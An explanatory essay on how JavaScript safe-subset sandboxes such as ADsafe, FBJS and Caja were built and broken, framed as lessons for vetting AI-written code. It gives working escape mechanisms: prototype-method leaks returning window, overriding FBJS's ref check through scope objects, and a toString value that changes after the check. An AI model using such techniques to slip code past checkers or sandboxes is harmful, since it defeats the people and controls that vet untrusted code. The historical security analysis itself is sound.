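# What failed JavaScript safe-subset sandboxes imply for vetting AI-written code

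## What is a safe subset of JavaScript, and why was one wanted?

A safe subset of a programming language is a restricted part of it, designed so that no program written in it can harm the system that runs it. Between about 2007 and 2010, several companies and individual programmers built safe subsets of JavaScript, the language that web browsers run, because website owners wanted to put strangers' programs on their own pages. These systems all worked in much the same way. A tool read each untrusted program and either rejected it or let it run alongside sensitive data, such as the visitor's login cookie and private messages. Researchers broke the best-known of these systems. Developers now apply versions of the same approach to programs written by AI models, so it matters again how much we can learn about a program by checking its syntax.

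Finifter, Weinberger and Barth (2010), in *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets*, call the untrusted program the guest and the page that runs it the host. The same terms fit a server or desktop application that runs outside code. A *static checker* accepts or rejects guest code by reading its text, without running it. An *escape* happens when guest code gets powers that the host meant to withhold.

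### Why an iframe was not enough

Browsers keep websites apart by the same-origin policy. Van Acker and Sabelfeld's *JavaScript Sandboxing* defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host name and port in a page's address (https, www.example.com and 443, for example). Code that runs in one origin can reach only that origin's resources, unless another site explicitly allows more. But the policy does not isolate scripts within a page. When a page loads a script from another server with an ordinary script tag, the browser runs it in the page's origin, with all of the page's rights. In *Secure ECMAScript*, a 2008 talk to the committee that standardises JavaScript, Douglas Crockford complained that an advertisement or a widget therefore "gets the same rights as the site's own scripts".

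On 13 September 2009, an advertisement on the New York Times website took over the whole browser window and pushed fake antivirus software. Finifter and colleagues recount that the buyer had posed as the telephone company Vonage, bought the space directly from the paper, and then changed the advertisement. The paper thought it knew this customer. More often, a publisher rents space to an advertising network, which sublets it to another network, and so on until an advertiser buys it. The author of a program on the page may therefore be several contracts away from the page's owner.

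Sites could already isolate a stranger's program by loading it in an iframe, which is a page nested inside another page. If the iframe's page comes from a different origin, the same-origin policy keeps the program away from everything outside the frame. Some sites did this, but others didn't, partly for commercial reasons. An advertisement in a frame can't extend beyond its rectangle, and Maffeis and Taly, in *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript*, point out that this ruled out the better-paid kind that floats over the rest of the page. Facebook let any user write small applications that appeared on people's profiles, and it wanted these applications to interact with the rest of the profile, which a frame would have prevented. Microsoft's *ECMAScript, Mashups, and Security* describes the developer's choice as all or nothing, either total isolation with an iframe or total trust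 with a script tag.

Frames also isolated scripts only partly. Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi (2014) note in *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes* that a script in a frame could still open windows and contact servers. Microsoft's *Web Sandbox from Live Labs*, a blog post from the week of the Times attack, says that the malicious advertisement was in an iframe, as far as its writer understood. Frames' controls were also coarse, since HTML5's sandbox attribute could allow a frame either all browser plug-ins or none. A restricted language could let an advertisement start only fully patched versions of Flash Player.

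Sites could not review every program by hand either. Yahoo! planned to run outside applications on its own pages, and West (2008), in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, expected potentially thousands of them, with no engineering team to spare for reviews. Nagra and Samuel (2010), two engineers at Google, wrote in *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties* that large networks "can neither trust nor police developers". Most sites stripped every script out of outside content, but this also stopped the programs from working. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) remark in *Caja*, the specification of Google's system, that such cleaners "disinfect the patient but leave a corpse". The remaining option was to accept outside programs but restrict the language they could use.

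### The features that make JavaScript hard to restrict

A JavaScript *object* is a collection of named *properties*:

```
var book = { title: "Emma", pages: 474 };
```

A program can read a property in two ways. Dotted access, as in `book.title`, has the property's name written in the text. Computed access, as in `book[key]`, has an expression in square brackets, and the JavaScript engine works out the name only when the line runs. If `book.title` is "Emma", then `book[key]` also gives "Emma" when `key` holds "title", and so does `book["ti" + "tle"]`, although the word "title" appears nowhere in it. The difference matters to a checker, which typically works on the *syntax tree*, a structured form of the program's text. The tree for `book.title` contains the property's name as a constant, but the tree for `book[key]` contains only a reference to a variable, whose value depends on the running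 program.

Objects also inherit properties from other objects. The line `[3, 1, 2].sort()` works although the array itself has no property called "sort", because the engine follows the *prototype chain*. It looks for the name on the object itself, then on the object's prototype, which is another object, then on that object's prototype, and so on until it finds the name or runs out of prototypes and returns `undefined`. All the chains in a page end in one shared object, `Object.prototype`, so a function that the host adds there is available on every object in the page, including the guest's. Guest code can reach such shared objects without naming any global variable, and Microsoft lists this among the obstacles to combining programs safely. Some inherited properties also provide *reflection*, which lets a program inspect or reach its own objects, functions and scopes. For example, `"Emma".constructor`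 evaluates to the built-in function `String`, the same `String` that the host uses.

Variables that a script declares at the top level of a page are properties as well. They belong to the *global object*, whose name in a browser is `window`:

```
var greeting = "hello";
window.greeting;            // "hello"
```

Through `window`, a program can reach the network, stored data and the DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of objects that scripts use to read and change the page. There are many ways to get to `window` itself. *ADsafety* (Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example that for any page element `elt`, `elt.ownerDocument.defaultView` is `window`. A host that gives a guest direct access to one real paragraph of the page therefore gives it access to the whole page.

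The keyword `this` is another road. Inside a function it normally refers to the object on which the program called the function, but the same function can get a different `this` when the program calls it another way:

```
var cat = { name: "Tom", self: function () { return this; } };
cat.self();                 // the cat object
var f = cat.self;
f();                        // window
```

The call in the last line has no object in front of it, and under the rules of the time `this` then defaulted to the global object. The four lines therefore obtain the most powerful object in the page without mentioning `window` or any forbidden name.

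`eval` runs text as code, so `eval("2 + 3")` gives 5. A program can build that text while it runs, in which case a checker that works before the program starts can't inspect it.

*Implicit conversion* is the least conspicuous of these features. `"Chapter " + 7` gives "Chapter 7", because the engine silently converts the number into a string. When the value is an object, the engine obtains the string by calling a function that belongs to the object:

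```
"Chapter " + { toString: function () { return "seven"; } };   // "Chapter seven"
```

That line contains no call to `toString`, yet it runs a function supplied by the program's author. Politz and colleagues warn that such a function can also return a different string each time. A library that checks a value once and uses it later may then be using something other than what it checked.

Systems that relied mainly on a static checker banned such features outright, though the details differed. Finifter and colleagues sort the bans into three classes. The first covers global variables, so the guest must declare every variable before using it and may not write `this`. The second covers properties with dangerous names, such as `constructor`. The third covers constructs that a checker cannot verify, chiefly `eval` and computed property access.

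### Checker, rewriting and library

Banning computed access altogether would make the language miserable to program in, since any program that looks things up in a table uses it. The designers instead divided the work between the checker and code that runs together with the guest. Politz and colleagues, who credit the analysis to earlier work by Maffeis and others, find the same architecture in all the main systems. A static checker runs before the program reaches the browser and rejects what is almost certainly unsafe. A trusted run-time library stands between the guest and the browser's powers. Instead of a real page element, the guest gets a wrapper, an object that keeps the element out of reach and offers a limited set of operations on it. When the program's text doesn't show whether an operation is safe, rewriting replaces the operation with a call to the library, which performs a *run-time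 check*, a test that happens while the program runs.

The line `obj[name]` shows how this went in practice. A checker can easily refuse `obj.__proto__`, which in many browsers gives direct access to an object's prototype. It can't refuse `obj["__pro" + "to__"]` by looking for the name, because the name isn't there. Here is what `obj[name]` had to become in each system, as Politz and colleagues collected the forms:

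```
ADsafe         ADSAFE.get(obj, name)
Dojo Secure    get(obj, name)
Caja           $v.r($v.ro('obj'), $v.ro('name'))
Web Sandbox    c(d.obj, d.name)
FBJS           a12345_obj[$FBJS.idx(name)]
```

ADsafe's form is the simplest, and the guest's author has to type it because Crockford, who designed ADsafe, chose never to modify scripts. His checker, JSLint, rejects the raw `obj[name]`, so the author calls `ADSAFE.get` instead. That function compares the computed name with the forbidden ones and reads the property only if the name passes. Caja rewrites the code automatically and replaces more of it. It fetches each of the two variables with a library call, `$v.ro`, and then reads the property with a third call, `$v.r`. Web Sandbox turns the guest's variables into properties of an object `d` and reads the requested property with the function `c`.

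FBJS keeps the square brackets in a property access and passes only the property name through a function, `idx`. `idx` replaces a forbidden name with that of a useless property, and the engine then performs an ordinary read. Maffeis and Taly observe that disguising the name in the source doesn't help an attacker, because `idx` works on the resulting string. Another function, `ref`, wraps every occurrence of `this` and returns null if `this` is `window`. Facebook's preprocessor also adds an application-specific prefix, here `a12345`, to the guest's top-level names, so that the guest's `obj` cannot collide with one of Facebook's own variables.

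All this checking slowed programs down. Finifter and colleagues measured the effect in Firefox 3.5 with two small benchmarks that do little except read and write properties. Cajita, the smaller of Caja's two dialects, places its check directly in the program at each access, and it slowed reads by 21% and writes by 20%. Valija, the dialect that accepted more of ordinary JavaScript, makes a function call for every access, and it slowed reads by 1,493% and writes by 1,000%. Web Sandbox slowed them by 1,217% and 634%. Real pages would have slowed less because they do more than access properties, but these figures help explain why people in advertising liked the idea of a pure checker. A pure checker also suited chains of resellers, because each network can run the same static check on the same unmodified text, whereas it is hard to verify that another company has rewritten a program correctly.

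The systems appeared within about two years of each other. Facebook moved FBJS to version 1.0 in September 2007, and Laverdet (2007), in *Javascript on Facebook*, promised richer applications for developers and privacy protection for users. That November, Financial Cryptography (2007) reported that Ben Laurie had announced Caja, a Google project that treats a reference to an object as permission to use it. By August 2008 there were enough rival designs for the standards committee to hold a meeting about a secure version of the language, and Ecma International's *2008 ECMAScript Archives* list talks on FBJS, Caja's dialects, Jacaranda, Dojo Secure and ADsafe. Microsoft previewed Web Sandbox at its 2008 developers' conference, and Internet News' *Microsoft Puts 'Web Sandbox' Into Open Source* (2009) dates the code's release to January 2009.

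| System | Made by | Public by | How it restricts guest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADsafe | Douglas Crockford, Yahoo! | 2007 | Static check; the guest's author writes the library calls |
| FBJS | Facebook | 2007 | Rewriting, with run-time checks |
| Caja | Google | 2007 | Static check, then rewriting with run-time checks |
| Dojo Secure | Kris Zyp, for the Dojo toolkit | 2008 | Static check, with a library |
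| Jacaranda | David-Sarah Hopwood | 2008 | Static check |
| Web Sandbox | Microsoft Live Labs | 2008 | Rewriting, with run-time checks under the host's policies |

The distinction in the last column is a matter of degree. ADsafe counts as a static system, yet its library of some 1,800 lines contains about 40 tests of a value's type and about 50 calls to run-time assertions. The run-time systems also differed in how they restricted guests. Caja controlled which references a guest could get. According to *Kona notes* (Horwat, 2008), a record of a committee meeting, Web Sandbox gave out real references and limited what the guest could do with them. It also counted the statements the guest executed, so that a user could stop a program that ran too long.

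### What it means for a checker to be right

Kris Zyp, in *dojox.secure*, describes Dojo Secure's validator as ensuring that a script cannot access or modify any object outside those that the host specifically provides. Simon Willison (2008), a web developer, called the tool "brilliant and terrifying" and found it difficult to judge how secure the approach really was. He had good reason to. A claim of this kind covers every program that anyone might ever submit, and no number of trials with sample programs can establish it. Written out, the goal is:

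> For every program *p*: if the checker accepts *p*, then *p* is safe to run on the host.

A checker for which this holds is *sound*. "Safe" needs its own definition, which must cover every run of the program on any input. ADsafe's definition included the requirements that a guest cannot load new code or get a direct reference to a page element. A single accepted program that does harm disproves the claim, however many others the checker has handled correctly, and an attacker needs only one. Soundness does not limit how many programs a checker may reject, so a checker that rejects every program is sound but useless.

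The library has to meet an equally strict standard. In older computer security terms, it is a *reference monitor*, a component that every access to a protected thing must pass through. Politz and colleagues quote Anderson's founding work on the subject, which requires someone to verify that the monitor is tamper resistant and that it "is always invoked, and cannot be circumvented". In a JavaScript sandbox, tamper resistance means that a guest cannot replace `idx` or `ADSAFE.get` with its own function. Constant invocation depends on the checker and the rewriter, because any raw `obj[name]` they miss will bypass the library. To rule out circumvention, somebody has to know every other way to reach `window`. A reviewer can't certify the library without knowing exactly which programs the checker lets through, and in ADsafe's case the only specification of those programs was JSLint's source code.

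It would be convenient to have a checker that accepts exactly the safe programs and rejects exactly the others. ADsafe's falls well short of that, and deliberately. Consider a loop that adds up three prices:

```
for (i = 0; i < 3; i += 1) { total += prices[i]; }
```

A reader can see that `i` is always 0, 1 or 2 when the program uses it as a property name. JSLint's ADsafe rules still reject the loop because they check the form of the expression, and in an expression of the form `prices[i]`, `i` could be a dangerous name. They accept `prices[+i]` because the plus sign converts the value to a number, and no number is a dangerous name.

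A more sophisticated checker could follow `i` through the loop and accept the original, but no checker can classify every program correctly. Suppose a program runs a long computation and does something harmful only if the computation finishes. To classify all such programs correctly, a checker would have to determine from the text alone whether any given computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. So a checker that always returns a verdict must either reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. For security, rejecting some harmless programs is the better error, which is what Politz and colleagues mean when they call static checks "necessarily conservative".

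But each refusal burdens a programmer who did nothing wrong and who could have written for a less strict website. Rewriting reduces this burden by postponing the decision until the code runs. When `ADSAFE.get(obj, name)` runs, `name` is a known string, so the library only has to look it up among the forbidden names.

Crockford's documentation for ADsafe lists ten forbidden names, including `constructor`, `eval` and `prototype`, and JSLint also rejects names that start and end with an underscore. This is a *denylist*, which permits every name not on it, whereas an *allowlist* permits only approved names. ADsafe, Dojo Secure and Jacaranda all used denylists. Their designers wrote these lists for an otherwise empty page, but a real host may add properties that the designers never saw.

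## Why did lists of forbidden property names leak?

A denylist of property names protects a host only if the list's author knows every dangerous name a guest could use. In 2009, methods that website owners had added to their own pages would have let an advertisement approved by ADsafe take over about a third of America's most popular sites.

### The forbidden names

In *JSON, ADsafe, and Misty*, slides for the JavaScript standards committee, Crockford (2008) listed eleven words that guest code could not use and also banned every word that starts with an underscore. Dojo Secure's list was nearly the same. HCL Leap, a tool for building web applications, still uses Dojo's library, and HCL's *JavaScript Security* lists the same eleven words, plus `this` and every property name that begins or ends with a double underscore. Jacaranda also had a denylist, though Finifter and colleagues note that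 the details varied between systems.

| Forbidden name | What it gives a program |
|---|---|
| `eval` | A way to run text as code |
| `constructor` | The function that creates objects of a given kind |
| `prototype` | The shared object from which objects of that kind inherit |
| `arguments`, `callee`, `caller` | A running function's inputs, the function itself, and the function that called it |
| `call`, `apply` | A choice of what `this` refers to inside a function |
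| `valueOf` | In some circumstances, the global object |
| `watch`, `unwatch` | In Firefox at the time, a way to run a function whenever a property changes |

Every such list included `constructor`, for two reasons. First, a guest that reached the host's constructors could redefine them, and the host would then run the guest's code the next time it created a string (Finifter 2010, *Talk Notes*). Second, a constructor is itself a function, and the constructor of every function is `Function`, which turns text into runnable code much as `eval` does. A guest with access to `constructor` could therefore get from an ordinary string to `Function` in two steps.

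Other dangers were harder to guess from a property's name. Maffeis and Taly point out that under the language's rules at the time, calling `valueOf()` with no object in front of it returned `window`. The array methods `sort`, `concat` and `reverse` could also return `window`, depending on how a program called them. To compile a complete list, somebody has to know what every built-in function returns in every situation, in every browser that visitors might use. Crockford warned in his slides that browsers kept changing and that the changes brought new weaknesses. His own list changed too, and the version in ADsafe's later documentation no longer includes `apply` and `call` but does include `stack`.

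The rule about underscores banned whole families of names at once, including `__proto__`, through which a guest could change the behaviour of the host's own objects, and several extensions that browser makers had added to the language. The wrappers in ADsafe's library also depended on this rule because, according to Politz and colleagues, each one kept the real page element in a property called `___nodes___`.

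Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets*, call it intractable in general to work out which names a JavaScript program will use before it runs, so a checker alone could not enforce the list. `ADSAFE.get` and Dojo's `get` therefore checked computed names against the list at run time. This caught disguised names, but both checks used the same list, so any dangerous name the designers had left out would pass both.

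### What a name reaches

Suppose that a website's developers want a quick way to turn text into capitals, and add a method to the object from which all strings inherit:

```
// in the host's own script
String.prototype.shout = function () { return this.toUpperCase() + "!"; };

// in the guest's script
"hello".shout();            // "HELLO!"
```

Web developers often added convenience methods like this. The guest's string has no property called "shout", so the engine follows the prototype chain and finds the host's function there. The checker, which ran earlier and perhaps at another company, had allowed the name because it was on no list of forbidden names. On an empty page the guest's line would have failed, since no such method would exist.

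`shout` is harmless, but Finifter's talk describes a host method that would do damage, `evalMe`, which passes the string to `eval`. ADsafe forbids a guest to write `eval`, but the guest can call `evalMe` instead. The forbidden word then appears only in the host's code, which no checker scans.

A property name in a program is a request for whatever the engine finds first under that name when the line runs. The checker's verdict is therefore about the guest and a particular host together. The condition for a sound checker in the previous section spoke of "the host" as if there were only one, and for ADsafe that one was the empty page. What a publisher needs is stronger:

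> For every program *p* and every host page *h*: if the checker accepts *p*, then *p* is safe to run on *h*.

No checker that reads only *p* can guarantee this as long as *p* may use names that *h* is free to define, because those definitions aren't in *p*. Yet in Dojo's documentation, *dojox.secure.capability*, Zyp wrote of a script that "if it passes and it can be eval'ed, it should be safe", without mentioning the page.

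### How the problem came to light

Maffeis and Taly, working with John Mitchell at Stanford, discovered the problem while trying to prove that a guest accepted by the 2007 version of ADsafe could never reach the properties of `window`. Such a proof has to start from a description of the objects that exist when the guest begins to run. While setting up the proof, they realised that the hosting page could put dangerous functions among those objects without the page's owner noticing.

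Prototype, a very common JavaScript library that sites loaded as prototype.js, gave every string a method that ran the string's contents as code. Any real site that used Prototype had therefore in effect installed something like `evalMe`.

After Maffeis and Taly reported the problem to Yahoo!, ADsafe's documentation was changed to require that hosts not add methods to the built-in prototypes that could breach the containment. They considered this only a partial solution, because it leaves the editor of each page to satisfy a complicated requirement with no guidance on how. Finifter and colleagues found the requirement hard to reconcile with the documentation's claim that ADsafe made guest code safe "on any web page". The documentation now reads "on a web page".

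Maffeis and Taly proposed that each host publish two lists, one of names that advertisements must not write to and one of names that they must not read. A checker would then reject any advertisement that mentioned a listed name. The lists give the checker the facts it was missing, but somebody still has to find the dangerous names on every page, and Maffeis and Taly had no automatic way to do this. Each advertisement would also have to be checked separately for every page. Finifter and colleagues objected that the underlying language still relied on a denylist.

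Gatekeeper, a system by Salvatore Guarnieri and Benjamin Livshits, went further and analysed the guest together with all the host page's code. That is the right thing to check, but an advertising network usually doesn't have the source code of every publisher's website.

Facebook was better placed to use a denylist because it wrote both the page and the rules for guests. Maffeis and colleagues argue that a denylist can work where the checker's author knows in advance every function that the host has loaded. But the author also has to examine those functions. In 2008 Maffeis and Taly found two methods in Facebook's own libraries, one of them a text-encoding function available on every string, that could return `window` to a guest. Facebook fixed both within hours by adding a test of `this`.

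### Ninety websites in an instrumented browser

ADsafe's condition would be easy for publishers to meet if they seldom extended the built-in prototypes. Finifter, Weinberger and Barth measured how often real sites broke it. In May 2009 they took the hundred most visited websites in the United States, as ranked by the traffic-measurement company Alexa. They dropped one duplicate and nine adult sites, which they were unsure their university allowed them to visit at work. They used one page from each of the remaining 90 sites, replacing the home page with a more typical page if it was only a splash page. For Facebook, for example, they used the first page shown after login.

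The researchers modified WebKit, the browser engine then used by both Safari and Chrome, to record the program's memory as a graph, with every JavaScript object as a point and every property that refers to another object as an arrow. They wanted to know which objects a guest could reach on the real page but not on an empty one.

The researchers had a proxy insert a small script, the "maximal guest", before everything else on the page. It created one object of each of twelve built-in types that ADsafe allows. The browser then followed references from those objects and marked everything it reached as vetted, on the assumption that ADsafe's designers had checked whatever a guest can reach on an empty page. It skipped properties whose names ADsafe forbids, except `__proto__`. A guest can't write that name, but the engine follows the property whenever the guest's code reads an inherited property.

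Everything else counted as unvetted, including `document`, which exists on an empty page, though a guest can't reach it there. The browser then loaded the site. Each time one of the site's scripts attached an unvetted object to a vetted one, the browser recorded a suspicious edge. If a site had defined `shout`, the edge would have run from the shared string prototype to the new function. A second script, inserted after the end of the page's HTML, stopped the recording.

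A suspicious edge may be harmless, since a guest gains nothing from a function that capitalises text. The researchers therefore read the source code of the exposed functions and tried to write an advertisement that would pass ADsafe's rules and still escape. They stopped at the first success on each site. Simple text searches for `eval` and `return this` sped up the work, and the whole review took only hours.

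Of the 90 pages, 53 exposed at least one new property to guests, and 33 were exploitable. In every case the team examined, an escaped guest could run any code with the host's full authority. The average page had 16.2 suspicious edges, and the worst had 72. Of the 23 pages with 20 or more, 22 were exploitable. The exception was tagged.com, which exposed data but no functions. The New York Times site, which served a malicious advertisement that September, had 61 suspicious edges and so was among the exploitable pages.

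The other eleven exploitable pages had fewer than 20 edges, and people.com, the website of a celebrity magazine, had exactly one. Its developers had given strings a method called `right`, which returns the last few characters. Here is a condensed version:

```
String.prototype.right = function (n) {
    var text = String(this);
    if (n > text.length) { return this; }      // the shortcut
    return text.slice(text.length - n);
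};
```

`right(n)` returns the last `n` characters of a string, so `"chapter".right(3)` gives "ter". If the caller asks for more characters than the string has, the function returns `this`, which is normally the original string. But as the cat example in the previous section showed, `this` depends on how a program calls the function. A guest can copy `right` into a variable and call it with no string in front, which makes `this` refer to `window`. With a large enough `n`, the function then returns `window` to the guest. ADsafe bans the word `this` in guest code to prevent such leaks, but here the word is in the magazine's code. If the developer had written `return String(this)`, the guest would have received harmless text.

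Twitter's page had 60 suspicious edges and used the Prototype library. Prototype adds a method called `evalScripts` to strings, which finds script tags in a string and runs whatever they contain. This is reasonable if the library's users call it only on their own text. Finifter and colleagues cite the lack of actual attacks on Twitter as evidence that this assumption held. It would have failed as soon as Twitter accepted an ADsafe advertisement, because the advertisement could have called the method on text of its own. The same attack would have worked on every other site that used the library.

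The figure of 33 is a lower bound. The researchers may have missed exploits, and an implementation error left numbers and booleans out of the maximal guest, so they would not have noticed methods that a site had added to those types. However, the study counted sites that would have been open to attack if they had carried ADsafe advertisements, and it does not record any attacks. In *Analysis and Enforcement of Web Application Security Policies*, Weinberger (2012) reports that web developers had, with limited exceptions, not adopted the policy tools researchers proposed. The hundred most popular sites may also use more complicated JavaScript than most, but they are still the sites that matter for a system meant to carry advertising. The result was bad enough that when Politz and colleagues later verified ADsafe, they had to assume unmodified prototypes, while admitting that pages often violate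 that assumption.

Finifter and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect publishers to clean up their pages. A publisher who has to rewrite a website to suit one advertising network will probably sell the space to another. Even a clean page can become dangerous again with the next update, since developers like the one who wrote `right` have no reason to think about advertisements.

### Blancura

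The team's remedy was to replace the denylist with an allowlist. Approving names one by one would not have been enough, because a host can attach a new function to an approved name as easily as to any other. Their system, Blancura, gives each guest a private set of names instead. Every property name in the guest's code has to begin with a prefix that belongs to that guest alone:

```
obj.foo = bar;                      // rejected
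obj.BLANCURA_GUEST1_foo = bar;      // accepted
```

ADsafe already required each advertisement to have an identifier that was unique on its page, and Blancura builds the prefix from it. For computed names, the library tests for the prefix at run time, where ADsafe would have checked its denylist. A guest on people.com could no longer reach `right`, because it could use only the name `BLANCURA_GUEST1_right`, and no property has that name. The checker still works without information about the host, provided that publishers don't add properties under a guest's prefix. None of the 90 sites had done so.

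The prefix also cuts guests off from useful built-in methods such as `indexOf`, which finds one piece of text within another. Blancura's library therefore gives approved methods a second name:

```
String.prototype.BLANCURA_GUEST1_indexOf = String.prototype.indexOf;
```

Somebody has to examine each method before adding it in this way, much as they would when writing a denylist. But if Blancura's designer forgets a safe name, an advertisement doesn't work and its author will complain, whereas a dangerous name missing from a denylist can let a guest escape.

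Nobody would want to type these prefixes by hand, so the researchers wrote a compiler that adds them to any program that ADsafe accepts. The compiler leaves a program unchanged if the prefixes are already there, so it can also serve as the checker. A program complies if the compiler's output is identical to the input. Each network in a chain of resellers can repeat the test without adding the prefix twice, and a publisher who distrusts the networks can run it again at the end.

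The change was a 43-line patch to ADsafe's checker. Every Blancura program is also a valid ADsafe program, so any hole in Blancura's language would also exist in ADsafe. Longer names did not measurably slow programs, because the JavaScript engine converts property names into numbers before it runs the code. Run-time checks in Caja and Web Sandbox had slowed programs in the same team's benchmarks, but those systems generally let their designers allow only approved properties. Blancura provided much of that benefit without a check at every access.

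Blancura still leaves a gap because, to stay compatible with ADsafe, it permits a JavaScript loop that lists the names of an object's properties, including inherited ones. A guest can use this loop to detect other advertisements on the page by their prefixes, or to read a sensitive name if the host has stored one in a shared prototype. The researchers saw no site in their sample that stored sensitive names this way.

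Implicit conversion is a more serious gap because it lets a guest run a method such as `toString` without naming it, so banning the name doesn't prevent the call. If a host has replaced the standard `toString` or `valueOf` with a vulnerable function, a guest may be able to escape through it. Among the 90 sites, only Facebook had replaced one of these methods, and its version was harmless.

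## How did guest code defeat the run-time checks?

A denylist fails when it omits a dangerous name, but the functions that enforced the lists could fail too. FBJS's `idx` and `ref` and the library behind ADsafe were ordinary JavaScript that ran in the same page as the guest and shared its *heap*, the memory that holds a program's objects. Between 2008 and 2011, researchers found that a guest could defeat these functions by replacing a check with its own function or by passing the check a value that changed afterwards. Facebook and Crockford fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

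### The test in `ref`

FBJS replaced every `this` in a guest's program with `ref(this)`, which returned null for `window` and let every other value through. `ref` was therefore a denylist with one entry, while `idx` checked computed property names against a longer list. `ref` could protect the page only if `window` was the sole dangerous object that `this` could refer to, and if the name `ref` referred to Facebook's function whenever the guest's code ran. In late 2008 Maffeis and Taly tried to prove that a Facebook application could not reach `window`, and found that neither condition held.

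### How a guest got hold of its own variables

When a program uses a variable, the engine has to decide which variable of that name it means:

```
var greeting = "hello";
function leave() {
    var greeting = "goodbye";
    return greeting;            // "goodbye"
}
```

The engine looks first in the innermost *scope*, the region of the program in which a set of variables is visible. If the name isn't there, it tries the next scope outwards, and so on up to the global object. The inner `greeting` therefore hides the outer one. Under the third edition of the language standard, which applied at the time, each scope was an object with the variables as its properties. A program used these *scope objects* constantly, but it normally couldn't store one in a variable or add a property to it.

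Exception handlers provided a way. A program can signal a problem by throwing a value, and a `catch` block receives the value under a name of the programmer's choice:

```
try {
    throw "out of paper";
} catch (problem) {
    report(problem);            // "out of paper"
}
```

The name `problem` exists only inside the `catch` block, and the engine created a small scope object to hold it. The thrown value could be a function. If the `catch` block then called `problem()`, the engine treated the function as a property of the scope object, much as `self` was a property of the cat in the earlier example. Inside the function, `this` referred to the scope object, so the guest could get the object by having the function return `this`. The standard had a special rule that replaced the scope object with `window` when code called a function held in an ordinary local variable, but the rule did not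 cover variables bound by `catch`.

Named functions had the same effect. JavaScript lets a programmer give a function a private name that only the function itself can use, so that it can call itself. The engine stored this name in another small scope object, and when the function called itself by that name, `this` referred to the new object.

In both cases the sandbox had rewritten the guest's `this` as `ref(this)`, and `ref` returned the scope object unchanged because that object wasn't `window`. Maffeis and Taly remark that `ref` treated it like "any other innocuous object".

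### How the guest replaced the check

A scope object is dangerous because adding a property to it creates a variable. Facebook's preprocessor added a prefix to the guest's own variables, so a variable declared as `ref` became `a12345_ref` and did not interfere with Facebook's function. But the preprocessor did not rename properties, since a program that reads `book.title` needs the property to be called `title`. It rejected some property names, but not `ref` or `idx`.

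The guest could therefore add to its scope object a function called `ref` that returned its argument unchanged. The engine then found the guest's `ref` before Facebook's, just as it finds the inner `greeting` before the outer one. Every `ref(this)` in that scope now called a function that checked nothing, so `this` could again produce `window`. A guest could replace `idx` in the same way.

Tamper resistance failed, which is the first of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The preprocessor had worked correctly, and the guest code had not bypassed any of the inserted calls. Tamper resistance failed again in 2026, when guest code could overwrite the sanitizer of a newer sandbox.

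Maffeis and Taly demonstrated the flaw with an application that opened an unauthorised pop-up window. The same access would have let an attacker read the page's cookie, change the user's profile, interfere with other applications or suppress Facebook's advertisements.

The two leaky methods in Facebook's libraries, `htmlEncode` and `setSendSuccessHandler`, needed no scope object. They returned their own `this`, like the `right` method on people.com. The preprocessor inserted `ref` only into guests' programs, so it offered no protection here.

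### Why the browser made a difference

The library leaks worked in every browser that ran JavaScript. The scope attacks worked only in some, because browsers disagreed about what `this` should be in the two unusual calls. Maffeis and Taly found these values:

| Browser | Function called in a `catch` block | Named function that calls itself |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | scope object | scope object |
| Chrome and Opera | scope object | `window` |
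| Firefox | `window` | scope object |
| Internet Explorer 7 | `window` | `window` |

Each "scope object" entry in the table marks a case where the browser followed the standard and the attack worked. Safari followed the standard in both cases, so both attacks worked there. Neither worked in Internet Explorer 7, which broke the standard both times. Browsers that broke the standard gave the guest `window`, a more powerful object, but this was the only value that `ref` blocked, so the guest received null.

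So the safety of an FBJS program depended on the visitor's browser as well as on its own code and the page around it. Facebook could control the page, but had to support whatever browsers its users had.

Safari's developers were already changing one of these behaviours for unrelated reasons. In June 2008, Qian reported in *JavaScriptCore behaves differently from FF2/3 and IE when handling context* (2008) that Safari's engine handled functions in `catch` blocks differently from Firefox and Internet Explorer. He knew of no website that the difference had broken. Another developer, Oliver Hunt, observed that the other two browsers contradicted the specification, but proposed copying them anyway to improve compatibility and let the engine run `catch` blocks faster. Hunt made the change in August, and nobody in the discussion mentioned security. Maffeis and Taly still found Safari exposed at the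 end of the year, presumably because the released browser did not yet include the change.

The standard later removed the behaviour too. An appendix to *Annotated ECMAScript 5.1* lists the differences between the standard's third and fifth editions. Under the third edition, a function called in a `catch` block could add properties to its `this`, and those properties became variables in the block. Under the fifth edition, from 2009, `this` is `undefined` in such a call, and a function's private name is stored in an internal record instead of an object. Facebook's engineers had therefore overlooked a documented rule of the language, but it was so obscure that most browser makers had not followed it fully.

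### What Facebook repaired and what it left

Facebook fixed the flaws within 24 hours of the report. It moved `ref` and `idx` into a private object, `$FBJS`, and added that name to the forbidden property names. The rewritten code now called `$FBJS.ref(this)`. If a guest tried to put its own `$FBJS` on a scope object, the preprocessor changed the name to one that did nothing useful.

This protected the checks, but guests in some browsers could still get scope objects. Maffeis and Taly recommended that `$FBJS.ref` stop returning them. In their next paper, with Mitchell, they looked for a way to do this and concluded that no JavaScript expression can recognise a scope object in general. The standard gives each scope object an internal link to the next scope, but programs can't read that link.

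Maffeis and colleagues found a test that worked in Firefox. The library creates a variable with a reserved name, sets a property of the same name on `this`, and checks whether the variable has changed. Setting the property on an ordinary object has no effect on variables. If `this` is a scope that the engine searches for the function's variables, the variable appears to change, and the library can return null.

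The test detects the scope object of a named function because the function's own code lies inside that scope. It fails for exception handlers because the program creates the function before the `catch` block begins, so the engine never searches the block's scope when it looks up that function's variables. This failure mattered in Safari but not in Firefox, where the `catch` case gave `window`.

### A value that changed after the check

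The second way to defeat a check left the check itself intact. ADsafe's library had a method called `style`, with which an advertisement could change the appearance of its own part of the page. Style values can contain web addresses, from which the browser loads pictures and other files. Since ADsafe did not allow guests to load outside material through styles, the method began by searching the value for the letters "url":

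```
if (/url/i.test(value)) { error(); }
```

The part between the slashes is a *regular expression*, a pattern to search for in text, and the `i` after it makes the search ignore case. If the value contained a match, the method stopped with an error. Otherwise it applied the value to the page.

This check worked if `value` was a string. But if a guest passed an object, the engine called the object's `toString` function once for the search and again when the library used the value. The check was reliable only if both calls returned the same text, but the guest's author had written the function and could make the results differ.

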